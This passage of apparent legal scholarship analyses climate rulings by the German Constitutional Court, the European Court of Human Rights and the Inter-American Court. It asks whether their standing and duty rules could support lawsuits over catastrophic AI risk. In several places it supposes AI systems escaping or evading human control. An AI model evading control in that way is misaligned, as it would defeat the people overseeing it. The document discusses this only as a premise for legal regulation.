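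The complainants have evidence that Germany is doing too little. An expert council found the government's 2026 climate programme insufficient, according to *Rundschreiben 7*, a circular from Rechtsanwälte Günther to the complainants. But in 2021 the judges held that missing the 2030 target would not by itself violate the constitution, so the complainants need to show that the amendment removes the planning that protects later freedom. If they succeed, the doctrine would limit parliament's power to remove a safeguard it has created.

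Another complaint, filed in October 2024, concerns the loss of biodiversity. Article 20a covers nature, but biodiversity has no single budget like the one for carbon dioxide. Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2025) rely partly on research into planetary boundaries, which are proposed limits on how far people can disturb the Earth's natural systems. A ruling for the complainants would suggest that a court can work with a less exact limit, which would help anyone trying to apply the doctrine to AI.

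### Losing control of AI

A claimant who relies on intertemporal freedom as the judges framed it in 2021 needs a limited stock, a statute that lets people use it up, and a restriction the state will predictably have to impose later. The most dramatic AI argument is that people could permanently lose control of AI systems and so lose the power to govern themselves. That loss could be even harder to reverse than global warming and would affect every freedom.

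However, a loss of control would come from an AI system or the people who built it, not from a German law. In *Neubauer*, the later restrictions would come from parliament, which is why the judges could treat the statute as an early interference with freedom. An AI claimant would be asking the state for protection from others, so the court would apply the test that the climate complainants failed, along with the rules from the collider case on describing a credible danger.

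A stock that AI development uses up is also hard to identify. Nobody can measure how much control society has over its machines, even if one could say that the amount is limited and that each more capable model uses some of it up. Nor does training one model reduce by a known quantity the number of others that people can safely train. Limits on computing power do not solve this problem, because they usually apply to each model separately. A hundred models just below such a limit do not add up to one dangerous model the way a hundred small emissions add up to a large one.

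A claimant might do better relying on the right to vote. In 2021 the judges compared their reasoning to the court's rulings on the euro rescue funds, where it had held that voters can complain if parliament gives away so much control over public money that elections lose their meaning. A voter could make a similar complaint if parliament handed important public decisions to AI systems that nobody could later remove. That complaint would not cover a private company that trained a dangerous model without parliament's help.

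### An emergency stop for AI

The second AI argument is less dramatic and closer to *Neubauer*, because the claimant would be complaining about restrictions that the state itself would later impose. Suppose Germany lets hospitals, power companies and public offices become dependent on AI, and then learns that the systems are dangerous. It might have to shut them down at once, and people who had arranged their lives and businesses around these systems would lose far more than if the state had set limits early.

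This claimant would still have to show that the restrictions are predictable. The climate complainants could point to a carbon budget, the rate at which Germany was using it, and the year it would probably run out. Nobody can make such a calculation for AI. Developers may make their systems safe, in which case the state would never need an emergency stop, or a warning may come early enough for milder measures. The judges accepted considerable uncertainty about the size of the carbon budget in 2021, but everyone agreed that it was finite.

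The constitution also provides less support for an AI claim. Article 20a made the shrinking carbon budget a legal reason for stricter rules and obliged parliament to heed sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible damage. But it protects the natural foundations of life and animals, so it would apply to an AI disaster only if the disaster destroyed nature. Article 2(2) could require emergency measures to save lives, but parliament has not adopted a maximum AI risk, comparable to the Paris target, that a court could hold it to.

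There is also no obvious statute to challenge. The climate complainants challenged limits that expressly allowed specific amounts of emissions, whereas companies can usually train AI models because no law forbids it. The main rules for general-purpose models in Germany come from the EU's AI Act. The Constitutional Court reviews German law against the Basic Law mainly where EU law leaves parliament a choice, and in 2021 it had to confirm that the climate statute met this condition.

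If a claimant overcame these obstacles, the *Neubauer* remedy would suit AI better than an order to halt development. The court could require parliament to decide in advance which discoveries about AI systems would lead to which restrictions. For example, a law could require hospitals to keep a way of working without AI, and require a model to be taken offline if tests show that it evades human control. But parliament would have to leave room for new knowledge. The court approved open safety standards for that reason in *Kalkar*, and AI may be more like a new type of reactor than a fixed quantity of carbon dioxide.

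### The freedom to build and use AI

The Basic Law also protects developers and users, through the freedom to choose and practise an occupation, the freedom of scientific research and a general freedom to do as one likes. Companies based outside the EU can't invoke most of these rights, but their German customers can. A law banning a model would interfere with these freedoms immediately, and the state would have to show that the ban served a legitimate purpose, was likely to help, and went no further than necessary. A person demanding stricter regulation would have to prove a serious failure of protection, so German law favours whoever is defending an existing freedom.

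In climate cases, Article 20a partly offsets that advantage, because the freedom to emit carries less weight as warming gets worse. No comparable provision steadily reduces the weight of the freedom to use AI. Better evidence of danger could do so, but the state would have to produce that evidence.

Developers could even invoke intertemporal freedom against regulation, arguing that strict rules today would leave later generations with fewer choices by depriving them of medicines and other inventions. In *Neubauer*, people wanted to heat, travel and manufacture in 2020 and would still want to in 2035, so the judges could ask whether the law spread the same freedom fairly over time. The emergency-stop argument allows a similar comparison, between using AI freely now and being able to keep using it later. But when the danger is a permanent loss of control, a court would have to weigh the benefits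 of AI against a catastrophe of unknown probability.

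## KlimaSeniorinnen on who may sue and what a state must do

In Germany, people could challenge the climate statute because their own rights were at stake, no matter how many others shared the danger. The European Court of Human Rights is more constrained because the Convention rules out complaints on behalf of the public at large. On 9 April 2024, in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, its Grand Chamber decided how that rule applies to a danger that threatens everyone. The judges rejected the complaints of four elderly women who had suffered in heatwaves, but accepted the complaint of the association they belonged to. By sixteen votes to one, they found that Switzerland had breached Article 8.

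### Three refusals in Switzerland

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women living in Switzerland, whose average age is 73. In November 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss government and three federal authorities to do more about climate change. They wanted domestic emissions at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020 and 50% below by 2030. Most of their requests were for new legislation, but some were for enforcement of existing Swiss climate law. They argued that heat endangers older women more than other people. By their figures, older women accounted for nearly 90% of Switzerland's heat-related deaths in August 2018.

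The environment department refused to consider the requests. It reasoned that the women wanted to reduce carbon dioxide emissions worldwide, not only in their immediate surroundings, so their own legal position was not affected.

The Federal Administrative Court agreed in 2018. It reasoned that climate change would harm many groups, from infants to the winter tourism industry, and that women over 75 had no closer connection to the matter than the general public. The Federal Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in May 2020. It expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2040 and the Paris limit of "well below 2°C" some time later. It held that, because there was still time to act, the women's rights were not yet affected intensely enough, and that the women should pursue their aims through politics. Both courts left open whether the association itself could sue.

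### Why the four women were not victims

The European Court of Human Rights normally asks whether a state's conduct directly affects the applicant or creates a real risk of doing so. Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so almost anyone in Europe could pass that test, a difficulty that the Court's pollution cases had not raised. In other cases the Court has accepted complaints from members of a class of people with a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation, but for climate change that class would include practically everyone.

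The judges gave two reasons for not defining victims too broadly. People could use the courts to change general climate policy, which would upset the separation of powers, and the Court normally examines violations that have already occurred. But the judges also worried that if they defined victims too narrowly, even an obvious failure by a government might escape review. They added that the people whom climate change will harm most have little influence over the decisions being made now.

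They therefore set two conditions for an individual who complains that a state has failed to combat climate change:

- climate change must expose the applicant to harm, or a risk of harm, with high intensity;
- there must be a pressing need to protect the applicant individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

The judges called this threshold "especially high". They said they would consider how likely and how distant the harm is, how long it would last, whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable.

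The four women, born between 1931 and 1942, offered evidence about their own health as well as general statistics. One, who wore a pacemaker, had collapsed from the heat in her doctor's waiting room in 2015. She died while the case was pending. Another had to stay indoors during heatwaves and adjust her heart medication. A third had asthma and a chronic lung disease, and a doctor thought it highly probable that heatwaves caused by climate change had made her condition worse. The fourth also had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

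The Court accepted that older women are particularly vulnerable, but held that belonging to a vulnerable group is not enough. It found that none of the first three women had a critical medical condition that could not be alleviated by available measures, such as heat alerts or changes in their own routines, and that the fourth had described only what any older woman might experience in a heatwave. This is a severe reading of the evidence, since one could equally say that a woman who must spend hot days behind closed blinds has already lost part of her private life.

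On the same day, the same judges rejected another individual's complaint in *Carême v. France*. Damien Carême had been mayor of Grande-Synthe, a low-lying town on the French coast that rising seas threaten to flood. France's highest administrative court had ruled for the town and ordered the government to do more to cut emissions, but found Carême's personal interest too uncertain. By the time the Strasbourg court ruled, he had moved to Brussels as a member of the European Parliament and no longer owned or rented a home in Grande-Synthe. The judges held that he had no sufficient link with the town to be a victim of its flood risk. He also could not complain as its former mayor, because public authorities cannot bring cases against their own state under the Convention. The judges noted that almost anyone could have reason to feel anxious about future climate change, so accepting anxiety as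 a ground would allow complaints on behalf of the public.

### Why the association could sue

An association has no health to lose, and the Court confirmed that it therefore cannot be a victim of climate change. But an association can represent people who may be. The judges noted that climate cases are expensive and complex and that their outcome affects many people. They also drew on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives environmental organisations wide access to courts. To have association standing in a climate case, an organisation must:

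- be lawfully established in the country concerned, or have standing to act there;
- pursue, under its statutes, the dedicated purpose of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people in that country;
- be genuinely qualified and representative to act for people there who face specific threats or adverse effects from climate change.

The Court also considers whether the organisation is non-profit, whom it represents, how transparently it is run, and whether hearing it would serve the proper administration of justice. None of the people represented has to qualify as a victim. The association KlimaSeniorinnen met the test because of its statutes and membership, and because the Swiss courts had not heard the substance of the four women's case. The judges mentioned, without objecting, that its statutes also commit it to the interests of the general public and future generations.

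### The duties under Article 8

The Court held that Article 8 entitles people to effective protection by the state when climate change seriously threatens their lives, their health or the quality of their daily lives. It found it more doubtful whether Switzerland's failings threatened life directly enough for Article 2 to apply. Article 2 requires a real and imminent risk to life, though the Court said it would take into account that climate damage may be irreversible when applying this requirement. It left the question open and decided the case under Article 8 alone, observing that the state's duties under the two articles are largely the same.

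A state's primary duty is to adopt and apply rules capable of limiting climate change. The Court gives states a narrow margin of appreciation on whether to combat climate change and what targets to set, because the threat is grave and they have already committed themselves to carbon neutrality. On the means of reaching those targets, such as taxes, bans or subsidies, the margin is wide. Each state must aim to reach net neutrality within about three decades. In judging whether a state has kept within its margin, the Court asks whether the authorities have had due regard to the need to:

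1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify how much the country may still emit until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
2. set interim targets and pathways that could achieve the overall goal;
3. provide evidence of whether the country is meeting its targets;
4. keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
5. act in good time and consistently when making and carrying out the rules.

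The Court assesses these points as a whole, so a state that falls short on one is not necessarily in breach. The state must also help people adapt to the worst effects. It must give the public access to the information behind its climate policy, including the conclusions of relevant studies, and have procedures for taking the views of affected people into account.

Most of this list concerns planning and proof. A government can choose between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating, but it must be able to show that its choices add up to the necessary emissions cuts. Unlike the Dutch courts, the Strasbourg court did not prescribe a percentage reduction.

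### What Switzerland lacked

Switzerland's climate law required a 20% cut in emissions by 2020, even though the government's own 2009 assessment found that industrialised countries needed to cut by 25–40%. Switzerland missed its target. Its emissions were about 19% below 1990 levels in 2020, a year of mild weather and pandemic restrictions, but averaged only about 11% below between 2013 and 2020.

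Parliament then passed a stricter law, but voters rejected it in a referendum in June 2021. A stopgap measure set small annual emissions cuts until 2024. In 2023 voters approved a new Climate Act, which aimed for net zero by 2050, set interim targets from 2031 and left the government to propose concrete measures "in good time". When the judges adopted their decision in February 2024, the Act was not yet in force and no legislation covered the years from 2025 to 2030.

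Switzerland argued that voters had rejected particular measures, not climate protection itself. The Court replied that the gap in the legal framework existed regardless of how a country organises its lawmaking. A government therefore cannot use a referendum defeat to excuse having no framework, although voters may choose how the state meets its duty.

The Court also criticised Switzerland for never trying to calculate a carbon budget. The government said there was no established method for doing so. The Court preferred the German judges' reasoning in *Neubauer*, that a country can work out a budget despite disagreements over how to share the world's remaining emissions. KlimaSeniorinnen had estimated Switzerland's budget at 0.44 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, based on an equal per-person share of the remaining global emissions that would give a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C.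 Under the government's plans, the country would use that up by around 2034. The Court noted the estimate but did not adopt it as a limit.

### The right to a hearing

The Court also unanimously found a breach of Article 6, the right to a court hearing, which neighbours of Swiss nuclear plants had invoked without success. Article 6 does not give anyone the right to sue to make parliament pass a law, so most of the association's original requests fell outside it. The rest concerned the authorities' failure to carry out existing climate measures. The Swiss courts should have given the association a proper hearing on that part, but they did not seriously consider the scientific evidence or decide whether the association could sue.

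In the nuclear cases, the residents had failed mainly because they could not show that the danger was imminent. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights relaxed that requirement for climate change. If future harm is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the state acts, a case should not be kept out of court only because the harm is not strictly imminent. The four women's own Article 6 complaints still failed, because enforcing the existing law would have had too remote an effect on each of them.

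### Judge Eicke and the problem of causation

Tim Eicke, the British member of the court, was the only judge to vote against the finding on Article 8. He accused the majority of exceeding the permissible limits of interpreting the Convention in light of changing conditions. He saw no basis in the text for either the new right to protection from climate change or the new rule on associations. He would have found a breach of Article 6 and perhaps a procedural breach of Article 8. He also worried that the judgment would raise false hopes about what litigation can achieve, and distract governments from improving their climate policies by making them defend those policies in court.

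The majority answered that the Convention must be interpreted in light of present conditions, and that European states had recognised the threat and promised to address it. This answer is fairly convincing on the new duties, because the Court had applied Article 8 to pollution for decades and had long required states to regulate dangerous activities. Eicke's objection to the standing rule is stronger. The Court had previously let organisations complain for people who could not act for themselves, including a young man who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital and had no relatives. The Swiss women could act for themselves, and the association won on behalf of people like those the Court turned away in the same judgment. The best defence of the rule is that without it, a state could neglect climate change entirely and perhaps nobody would qualify to complain.

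*KlimaSeniorinnen and the Question(s) of Causation* (2024), by Vladislava Stoyanova, a human rights scholar at Lund University, criticises the Court's handling of causation. The Court distinguished four causal questions: whether emissions cause climate change, whether climate change endangers human rights, whether a state's conduct contributes to the harm or risk facing particular people, and how much responsibility one state bears among many. It relied on reports by the UN's climate panel, which no government disputed, to answer the first two. On the fourth, it agreed with the Dutch courts that each state is responsible for its own share.

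On the third question, the judges did not require proof that the harm would have been avoided if Switzerland had acted. It was enough that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". Yet when they examined Switzerland's failings, they discussed targets and legislative gaps and never applied this test to them. The test would have been awkward to apply. By the applicants' own figures, Switzerland accounts for 0.18% of the world's cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so a better Swiss law would have had almost no effect on the temperature of any heatwave. The association also did not have to identify any individual victim, so there was no particular person's harm to trace back to the state.

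One reply is that this kind of positive obligation exists to reduce risk, so a state breaches it by failing to regulate rather than by causing a specific injury. Another, familiar from *Urgenda*, is that requiring stricter proof would excuse almost every state. Both replies explain why states should have such a duty, but they explain less well why breaching it violates the rights of particular people, which the Convention normally requires.

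### Strasbourg's climate cases since 2024

The Court still makes it hard for individuals to bring climate cases. Peters (2026), in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, describes a growing number of inadmissible climate cases and attributes it largely to the strict victim test. In November 2025, three people and an environmental association lost *Fliegenschnee v. Austria*. They had wanted an Austrian minister to phase out the sale of fossil fuels, but *KlimaSeniorinnen* leaves the choice of such measures mostly to the state. One applicant, a farmer, also invoked the right to property because droughts threatened her land. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Fliegenschnee and Others v. Austria*, the Court found no support in its case law for extending that right to climate change and added that she would not have qualified as a victim anyway. Verfassungsblog's *High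 Thresholds and Wide Margins* (2026) reads the decision as applying the existing test rather than a stricter one.

Medical evidence has become important. The ECHR Blog (2025) concludes from *Fliegenschnee* that applicants must document how severely climate change affects them personally, and cannot rely only on evidence of the general risks from emissions. It notes that young applicants in a Norwegian case failed partly because they had no medical certificates confirming climate anxiety. A certificate does not guarantee success, as the Swiss women found.

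In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025, two environmental organisations and six individuals complained to the European Court of Human Rights that in 2016 Norway had licensed oil and gas exploration in the Barents Sea without properly assessing the effects on the climate. The Court held that the organisations had standing but the individuals did not. According to the Court's *Judgment concerning Norway* (2025), a state making such a decision must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and using the best available science. For oil and gas, the assessment must quantify the expected emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The public must be able to comment while all options are still open.

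The judges nevertheless unanimously found no violation. Norway had not fully assessed these emissions before it licensed exploration, but a company that finds oil needs further approval before producing any. The Court accepted that Norway could complete the assessment at that later stage, when people could still challenge the project. A government may therefore postpone part of an assessment, as long as it completes the work before allowing the harmful activity. Heri and Jamali (2025) note in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the judges also rejected claims about discrimination, Indigenous rights and access to an effective remedy.

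Mex Müllner, an Austrian in his forties with multiple sclerosis, may have a better chance than earlier individual applicants. Heat makes his symptoms much worse. According to Bluewin's *Wie die Klimaseniorinnen*, he can hardly leave home above 25°C and is almost completely paralysed above 30°C. He complained to the Court in 2021 that Austria's climate policy is inadequate and that its courts offer no remedy. His lawyer, Michaela Kroemer, says in Swissinfo's *Austríaco com esclerose múltipla processa país por omissão climática* that he could become the first person the Court recognises as a direct victim of climate change.

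Müllner clearly meets the first condition better than the Swiss women did, but he may have trouble with the second. He and his wife live in a house built to stay at about 20°C all year, and Austria could argue that this adaptation removes the pressing need to protect him. He could answer that being confined to a cool house is the loss of private life he complains about. The Court had not ruled by early July 2026, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

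### Who could sue over AI risk

Suppose a healthy resident of Vienna complains to the European Court of Human Rights that Austria has failed to protect her from an AI system that might escape human control. The harm she fears is death, so its severity is beyond dispute. She could also argue that no reasonable measure is available to reduce the harm, since nobody can adapt to such a system by changing their daily routine. On this point her case is stronger than that of the Swiss women, who could draw the blinds or turn on the air conditioning.

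The Viennese resident would still almost certainly lose. If she counted as a victim, so would everyone else in Europe, and the judges designed their test to avoid that result. Even before the climate cases, someone complaining about a future violation had to show, with reasonable and convincing evidence, that it was likely to affect them personally. The Swiss women could at least point to heatwaves that had already made them ill. If the Viennese resident relied on her anxiety about AI, the Court could give her the same answer it gave Carême.

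The misuse of AI might endanger some people more than others. A power failure caused by an AI-assisted attack could quickly kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home, and a transplant patient taking immunosuppressants would be at greater risk from an engineered pathogen. Doctors could document both conditions, but that would only show how badly an attack would hurt the applicant, and the Court would also consider how likely the attack is. The government could point to backup batteries or emergency plans, much as Switzerland pointed to its heat alerts. After an actual attack, an injured person could complain about that specific loss under the Court's ordinary rules, without meeting the climate test.

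An association would have a better chance if the Court let it use the rule from *KlimaSeniorinnen*, because it would not have to show that any of its members was a victim. The fact that everyone is equally exposed would then no longer defeat its claim. But the rule covers only climate change, and in the Land of Fires case the Court declined to apply it to toxic waste. An association suing over AI would have to persuade the Court to extend it.

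Some existing AI safety groups would still fail at least one of the three conditions. An American nonprofit with no right to act in Austria would not meet the first. A research institute might fail the second if its statutes commit it to promoting the safe development of technology but not to defending the human rights of people in the country. A new association could avoid both problems by drafting its statutes carefully.

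The third condition, that the people represented face specific threats, is harder to satisfy. A general AI safety organisation could recruit thousands of members and still struggle to name a threat specific to them. An association of people who rely on medical equipment at home would be closer to the Swiss association, since a long power failure would endanger its members in ways doctors could describe. It would have a good case for demanding protection against attacks on the grid, but a much weaker one for complaining about a loss of human control over AI, which would threaten its members no more than anyone else.

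## Whether the special climate rules carry over to AI

An association suing over AI in the European Court of Human Rights would want to use the standing rule that the Court created for climate change in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Climate exceptionalism is the view that this rule and the judgment's other new rules rest on features of climate change and apply only to it. If that view is right, a claim about AI falls under the Court's ordinary law on dangerous activities. Getting a case heard is harder under that law, but the Court may require more of the state once it hears one.

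### Why the Court wrote separate rules

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that "directly transposing" its older pollution case law to climate change would be "neither adequate nor appropriate", and that it needed a more tailored approach (para. 422). It said the older cases could offer guidance only up to a point (para. 414). In those cases, the Court noted, the harm comes from a specific source, so a court can tell who is in danger, trace the effects back to the source, and identify measures to take there (para. 415).

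They relied on the following features of climate change:

- Greenhouse gases come from a multitude of sources, and the total causes the harm (paragraph 416).
- The gases do their damage through a long chain of effects, which is hard to predict in time and place (paragraphs 416–417).
- Emissions come from basic activities such as housing, transport and farming, so a state must change policy across the whole economy (paragraphs 418–419).
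- Future generations will bear a growing burden but have no say in present decisions, in which short-term interests may prevail (paragraph 420).
- No government in the case disputed the findings of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC (paragraphs 432–436).
- States have committed themselves by treaty to act, each according to its responsibilities and capabilities (paragraphs 442 and 478).
- The damage may be irreversible, and the UN climate convention calls the problem "a common concern of humankind" (paragraphs 489 and 499).

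Some of the rules in *KlimaSeniorinnen* do not depend on these features. The Court had long held, outside climate cases, that a state can be responsible for failing to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of reducing the harm. When it held each state responsible for its own share of the problem, it cited a 2011 case in which both Belgium and Greece had violated the rights of an Afghan asylum seeker whom Belgium sent back to Greece. Someone suing over AI could therefore use both rules even if climate exceptionalism is correct. The rules in doubt are association standing, the especially high threshold for individuals, and the detailed duties on targets and carbon budgets.

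### Two readings of the Italian waste case

Less than ten months later, in the Land of Fires case, the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend association standing to toxic waste. The Court praised the five Italian associations as public watchdogs, but found no reason why their members could not bring their own applications, as some residents had. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* infers from the refusal that the Court does not regard widespread pollution as a common concern of humankind that generations must share. ClientEarth had intervened in the case to argue that associations speak for people who lack the money or expertise to sue.

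Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, thinks the Italian ruling suggests that *KlimaSeniorinnen* may stand as a "climate carve-out". Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, also concludes that the ruling reinforces the Swiss judgment's status as a special case. Neither defends the distinction between climate cases and other environmental cases. Sefkow-Werner points out that the judges based their climate rule partly on the Aarhus Convention, a general environmental treaty, and asks why environmental cases should not be able to borrow from the climate rule in turn.

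Two of the judges in the Italian case also rejected the distinction, for different reasons. Judge Serghides, who dissented, found that the waste case shared most of the features of climate cases: effects that could last for generations, special harm to vulnerable groups, pollution that crosses borders through a complex chain of effects, and a problem that spans many areas of policy. He would have applied the climate test for associations. On his approach, a claimant in an AI case could try to win by showing that the dangers of AI are like those of climate change.

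Judge Krenc also opposed treating climate change as exceptional, but he agreed that the associations should lose because the residents could bring their own cases. The Court did not require each resident to prove that the waste had caused their illness. In the Swiss case, a much stricter test had stopped the four women from bringing their own claims. Krenc's reasoning suggests that an association should be able to sue when individuals can't. That argument would help a claimant in an AI case more than comparing the features of AI and climate change would.

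The climate-only reading describes the Court's practice better. The judges acknowledged in paragraph 384 that the Italian pollution had many sources, but this made no difference to who could sue. No later judgment seems to have extended the association rule to another subject, and the organisations that gained standing against Norway were complaining about the climate. But the Court said it could not discern any other "special considerations" in the waste case, which implies that some might exist in other cases. It did not explain what they would be.

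The Court has also been more willing to carry over the substance of its climate law than its rule on standing. Heri (2025) notes in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* that the Court judged the danger from the Italian waste by the definition of a real and imminent risk from *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

### The features compared

Catastrophic AI risk resembles climate change in some respects, but the similarities differ depending on whether a system escapes human control or people misuse it.

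| Feature of climate change | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Many sources | Absent: a few companies train frontier models | Partly present: anyone with access could be a source |
| Harm from an accumulated total | Absent: one system could be enough | Absent: one attack could be enough |
| Long, unpredictable chain of effects | Present | Present, though experts can test some of the steps |
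| Arises from basic activities | Absent for training; increasingly present for use | Increasingly present |
| Undisputed science | Absent | Disputed: the weapons kill, but experts disagree about how much AI adds |
| Treaty commitments | Almost absent | Partly present for biological weapons |
| Burden on later generations | Present if the loss is permanent | Mostly absent |
| Weakness of ordinary politics | Disputed | Disputed |
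| Irreversible harm | Present | Present for the dead; society might recover |

The most damaging difference is that experts disagree about the danger from AI. In paragraph 436 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court took it as a fact that climate change threatens human rights, that states know this, and that they are capable of addressing it. A judge in an AI case would have to resolve a scientific disagreement that the judges in *KlimaSeniorinnen* did not face. A government would then cite the unpredictable chain of effects as a reason to doubt the danger, which might hurt the claimant.

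Treaty commitments are nearly as important, because they helped to narrow the margin of appreciation on climate targets. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the declaration is not binding. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, requires states to manage risks to human rights but sets no goal comparable to carbon neutrality. A claim about engineered pathogens has better support in the Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges states to prevent anyone from making biological weapons on their territory. That convention dates from 1972 and doesn't mention AI, so it supports a duty to prevent biological attacks more clearly than a duty to regulate AI models.

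The effect on later generations is harder to assess. If people permanently lost control of AI, everyone born afterwards would live with the result. But the Court was concerned with burden-sharing: people who delay cutting emissions leave a heavier burden to later generations. An AI catastrophe in the next few years would harm the same people who had failed to prevent it. A claimant could strengthen the parallel by emphasising a more distant catastrophe, but would then find it harder to show that the risk is imminent.

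The argument about politics has the same problem. Adults who fear AI can vote, unlike the unborn. A claimant could answer that AI brings immediate profits and military advantages while its danger remains uncertain, so short-term interests prevail even among voters who would suffer themselves. This is plausible, but it applies equally to preparing for pandemics. If judges relaxed their rules for this reason, they would struggle to say which subjects it excluded.

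### What ordinary law offers

Losing the climate rules would have some advantages for a claimant. Heri argues that the Court treats climate change as exceptional partly so that it can be more deferential on a politically sensitive subject. In the Land of Fires case it applied ordinary law and went further in several ways. It found a breach of the right to life, whereas in *KlimaSeniorinnen* it relied on Article 8 instead, which lets states weigh private life against aims such as economic well-being. It also used its pilot-judgment procedure, in which it tells a state to correct the systemic problem behind a large group of complaints. Heri says this was the first time it had done so in an environmental case.

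The ruling may have limited reach. Bernasconi (2025), in *Giustizia ambientale, diritto alla vita e responsabilità dello Stato*, writes that a later judgment has significantly limited the ruling's innovations on the right to life. The Court also intervened only after decades of dumping, so the case offers little guidance on a disaster that has not begun.

Ordinary law suits the way companies develop AI, because each developer is a specific source of risk that a state can act on. In *L.F. and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about a foundry in a residential area, the European Court of Human Rights suggested that Italy make the plant's environmental impact compatible with its surroundings or possibly relocate it. Italy could use its legal powers or negotiate with the company, and a government could do either with an AI developer. Unlike moving a foundry away from its neighbours, however, moving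 a data centre would protect nobody.

The claimant also would not necessarily have to show that training a model resembles running a chemical plant. In paragraph 509 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights placed complaints about climate policy among cases on activities that can by their nature endanger life, just after saying that emissions also come from everyday activities. If heating and farming can contribute to a danger of that kind, AI's harmless uses should not by themselves rule out a similar danger from AI.

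The obstacle is the ordinary victim test, which takes account of how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and, in some cases, how close the applicant lives to the source.

Two cases show how the Court applies this to new installations. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), people living near two liquefied natural gas terminals in Wales feared an explosion or a leak. No accident had occurred, but the Court accepted that the danger was closely enough connected with their private lives for Article 8 to apply. They lost because Britain had regulated the terminals adequately. In *Asselbourg v. Luxembourg* (1999), residents and a Greenpeace association objected to the permits for a new steelworks. The Court held that pointing to the general pollution risks of making steel was not enough to make them victims, so it rejected their complaint without examining whether the permits were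 adequate.

*Hardy and Maile* is the more useful precedent for an AI claimant, because it shows that the Court can examine how a state regulates a possible disaster before it happens. But the Welsh applicants lived beside the harbour, and the way gas burns was well understood. The resident of Vienna has no comparable connection with a data centre in Texas, so the ordinary test would probably exclude her, as the climate test would.

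The Italian applicants avoided this problem because their government had listed the affected municipalities, though Sefkow-Werner criticises the Court for relying on an incomplete list. She also observes that the Court examined Italy's general failures rather than each applicant's illness. A single resident of a listed municipality could therefore obtain a review of the whole policy. Nobody has listed the places that AI particularly endangers, and a list for a global catastrophe would have to include everywhere.

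An association could still use ordinary law for the narrower purpose of getting existing information. Article 10, on freedom of expression, protects access to such information under certain conditions, and the Court has accepted associations as victims in their own right when authorities refused them access. A group could ask its government for the results of official tests on AI models, and complain to the Court if the government refused. The state might cite national security or commercial secrets, and it would not have to carry out new tests.

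### Combining the two sets of rules

To challenge a government's failure to regulate frontier AI, an association would need to take some rules from each body of law:

- standing to represent affected people, from *KlimaSeniorinnen*;
- the duty to license and supervise dangerous activities, from the Court's ordinary case law;
- the precautionary approach to proof, from the Land of Fires case;
- a reading of "real and imminent" that takes account of irreversible harm, from paragraph 513 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

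A danger that a few companies create for everybody could fall under both the rule on association standing and the duty to supervise dangerous activities, which concerns the sources of a danger. A government would call the association selective for describing the danger as global and diffuse to gain standing, and then as the work of a few identifiable companies to establish the duty. But the two descriptions are compatible, because the first can refer to the victims and the second to the sources. Climate change has innumerable sources and victims, so the Court has never had to decide which of these justifies association standing. Judge Krenc's reasoning points to the victims, since he cared about whether individuals could bring their own cases.

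The Court would probably still refuse to combine them. It based association standing on an established European practice. Nearly all Council of Europe states have ratified the Aarhus Convention, and the Court's survey for *KlimaSeniorinnen* found that they generally let qualifying associations sue over the environment. There is no similar practice for AI. EU law lets approved consumer organisations sue companies that infringe the AI Act, but not governments that fail to regulate.

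The people each association would represent also differ. The Court kept individuals out of climate cases because climate change was affecting too many of them. Individuals complaining about AI would fail because they could not show that the harm was likely, and an association could not fix that by representing more of them. The Court would be more open to AI claims by associations if the evidence of danger became as strong as the evidence on climate change, because the remaining objection would be the number of people affected, and the Court created association standing to solve that problem.

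Until then, an association would do better to start in a country such as the Netherlands, where national law already lets it sue on the public's behalf. If it lost there, it could take the case to Strasbourg and cite another of Judge Krenc's arguments, that the Court should give weight to a national court's decision to hear an association.

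## The Inter-American opinions on irreversible damage and victims abroad

An association that sues in the Netherlands can at best make the Dutch government act, but most frontier AI developers work in the United States and China. People elsewhere therefore have reason to bring claims against those states directly. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, has held in two advisory opinions on the environment that a state can owe duties to people abroad who are endangered by activities on its territory. The European Court of Human Rights has refused to go that far. So far this disagreement has less practical effect than it might, because the Inter-American Court cannot hear a case against either the United States or China.

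### Control over the activity

In March 2016 Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about large construction projects in the Caribbean. Colombia feared that sediment and extra shipping would damage the sea on which the people of its San Andrés archipelago depend. The court answered in *The Environment and Human Rights* (2017), usually called OC-23/17.

Colombia suggested that a treaty protecting the Caribbean Sea might bring people in the protected area within the jurisdiction of the states that had joined it. The judges disagreed because, under the American Convention, a state answers to people over whom it has authority or effective control, and joining an environmental treaty doesn't give it such control over people on another country's islands. Joining a future treaty on AI safety would presumably not give a state control over people abroad either.

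For damage that crosses a border, however, the judges adopted a broader rule. The state where a harmful activity takes place controls that activity and can prevent the harm, so potential victims in other countries fall within its jurisdiction for the purposes of its duty of prevention. The state does not have to control the victims themselves, but a causal link must connect what happened on its territory to the violation of their rights.

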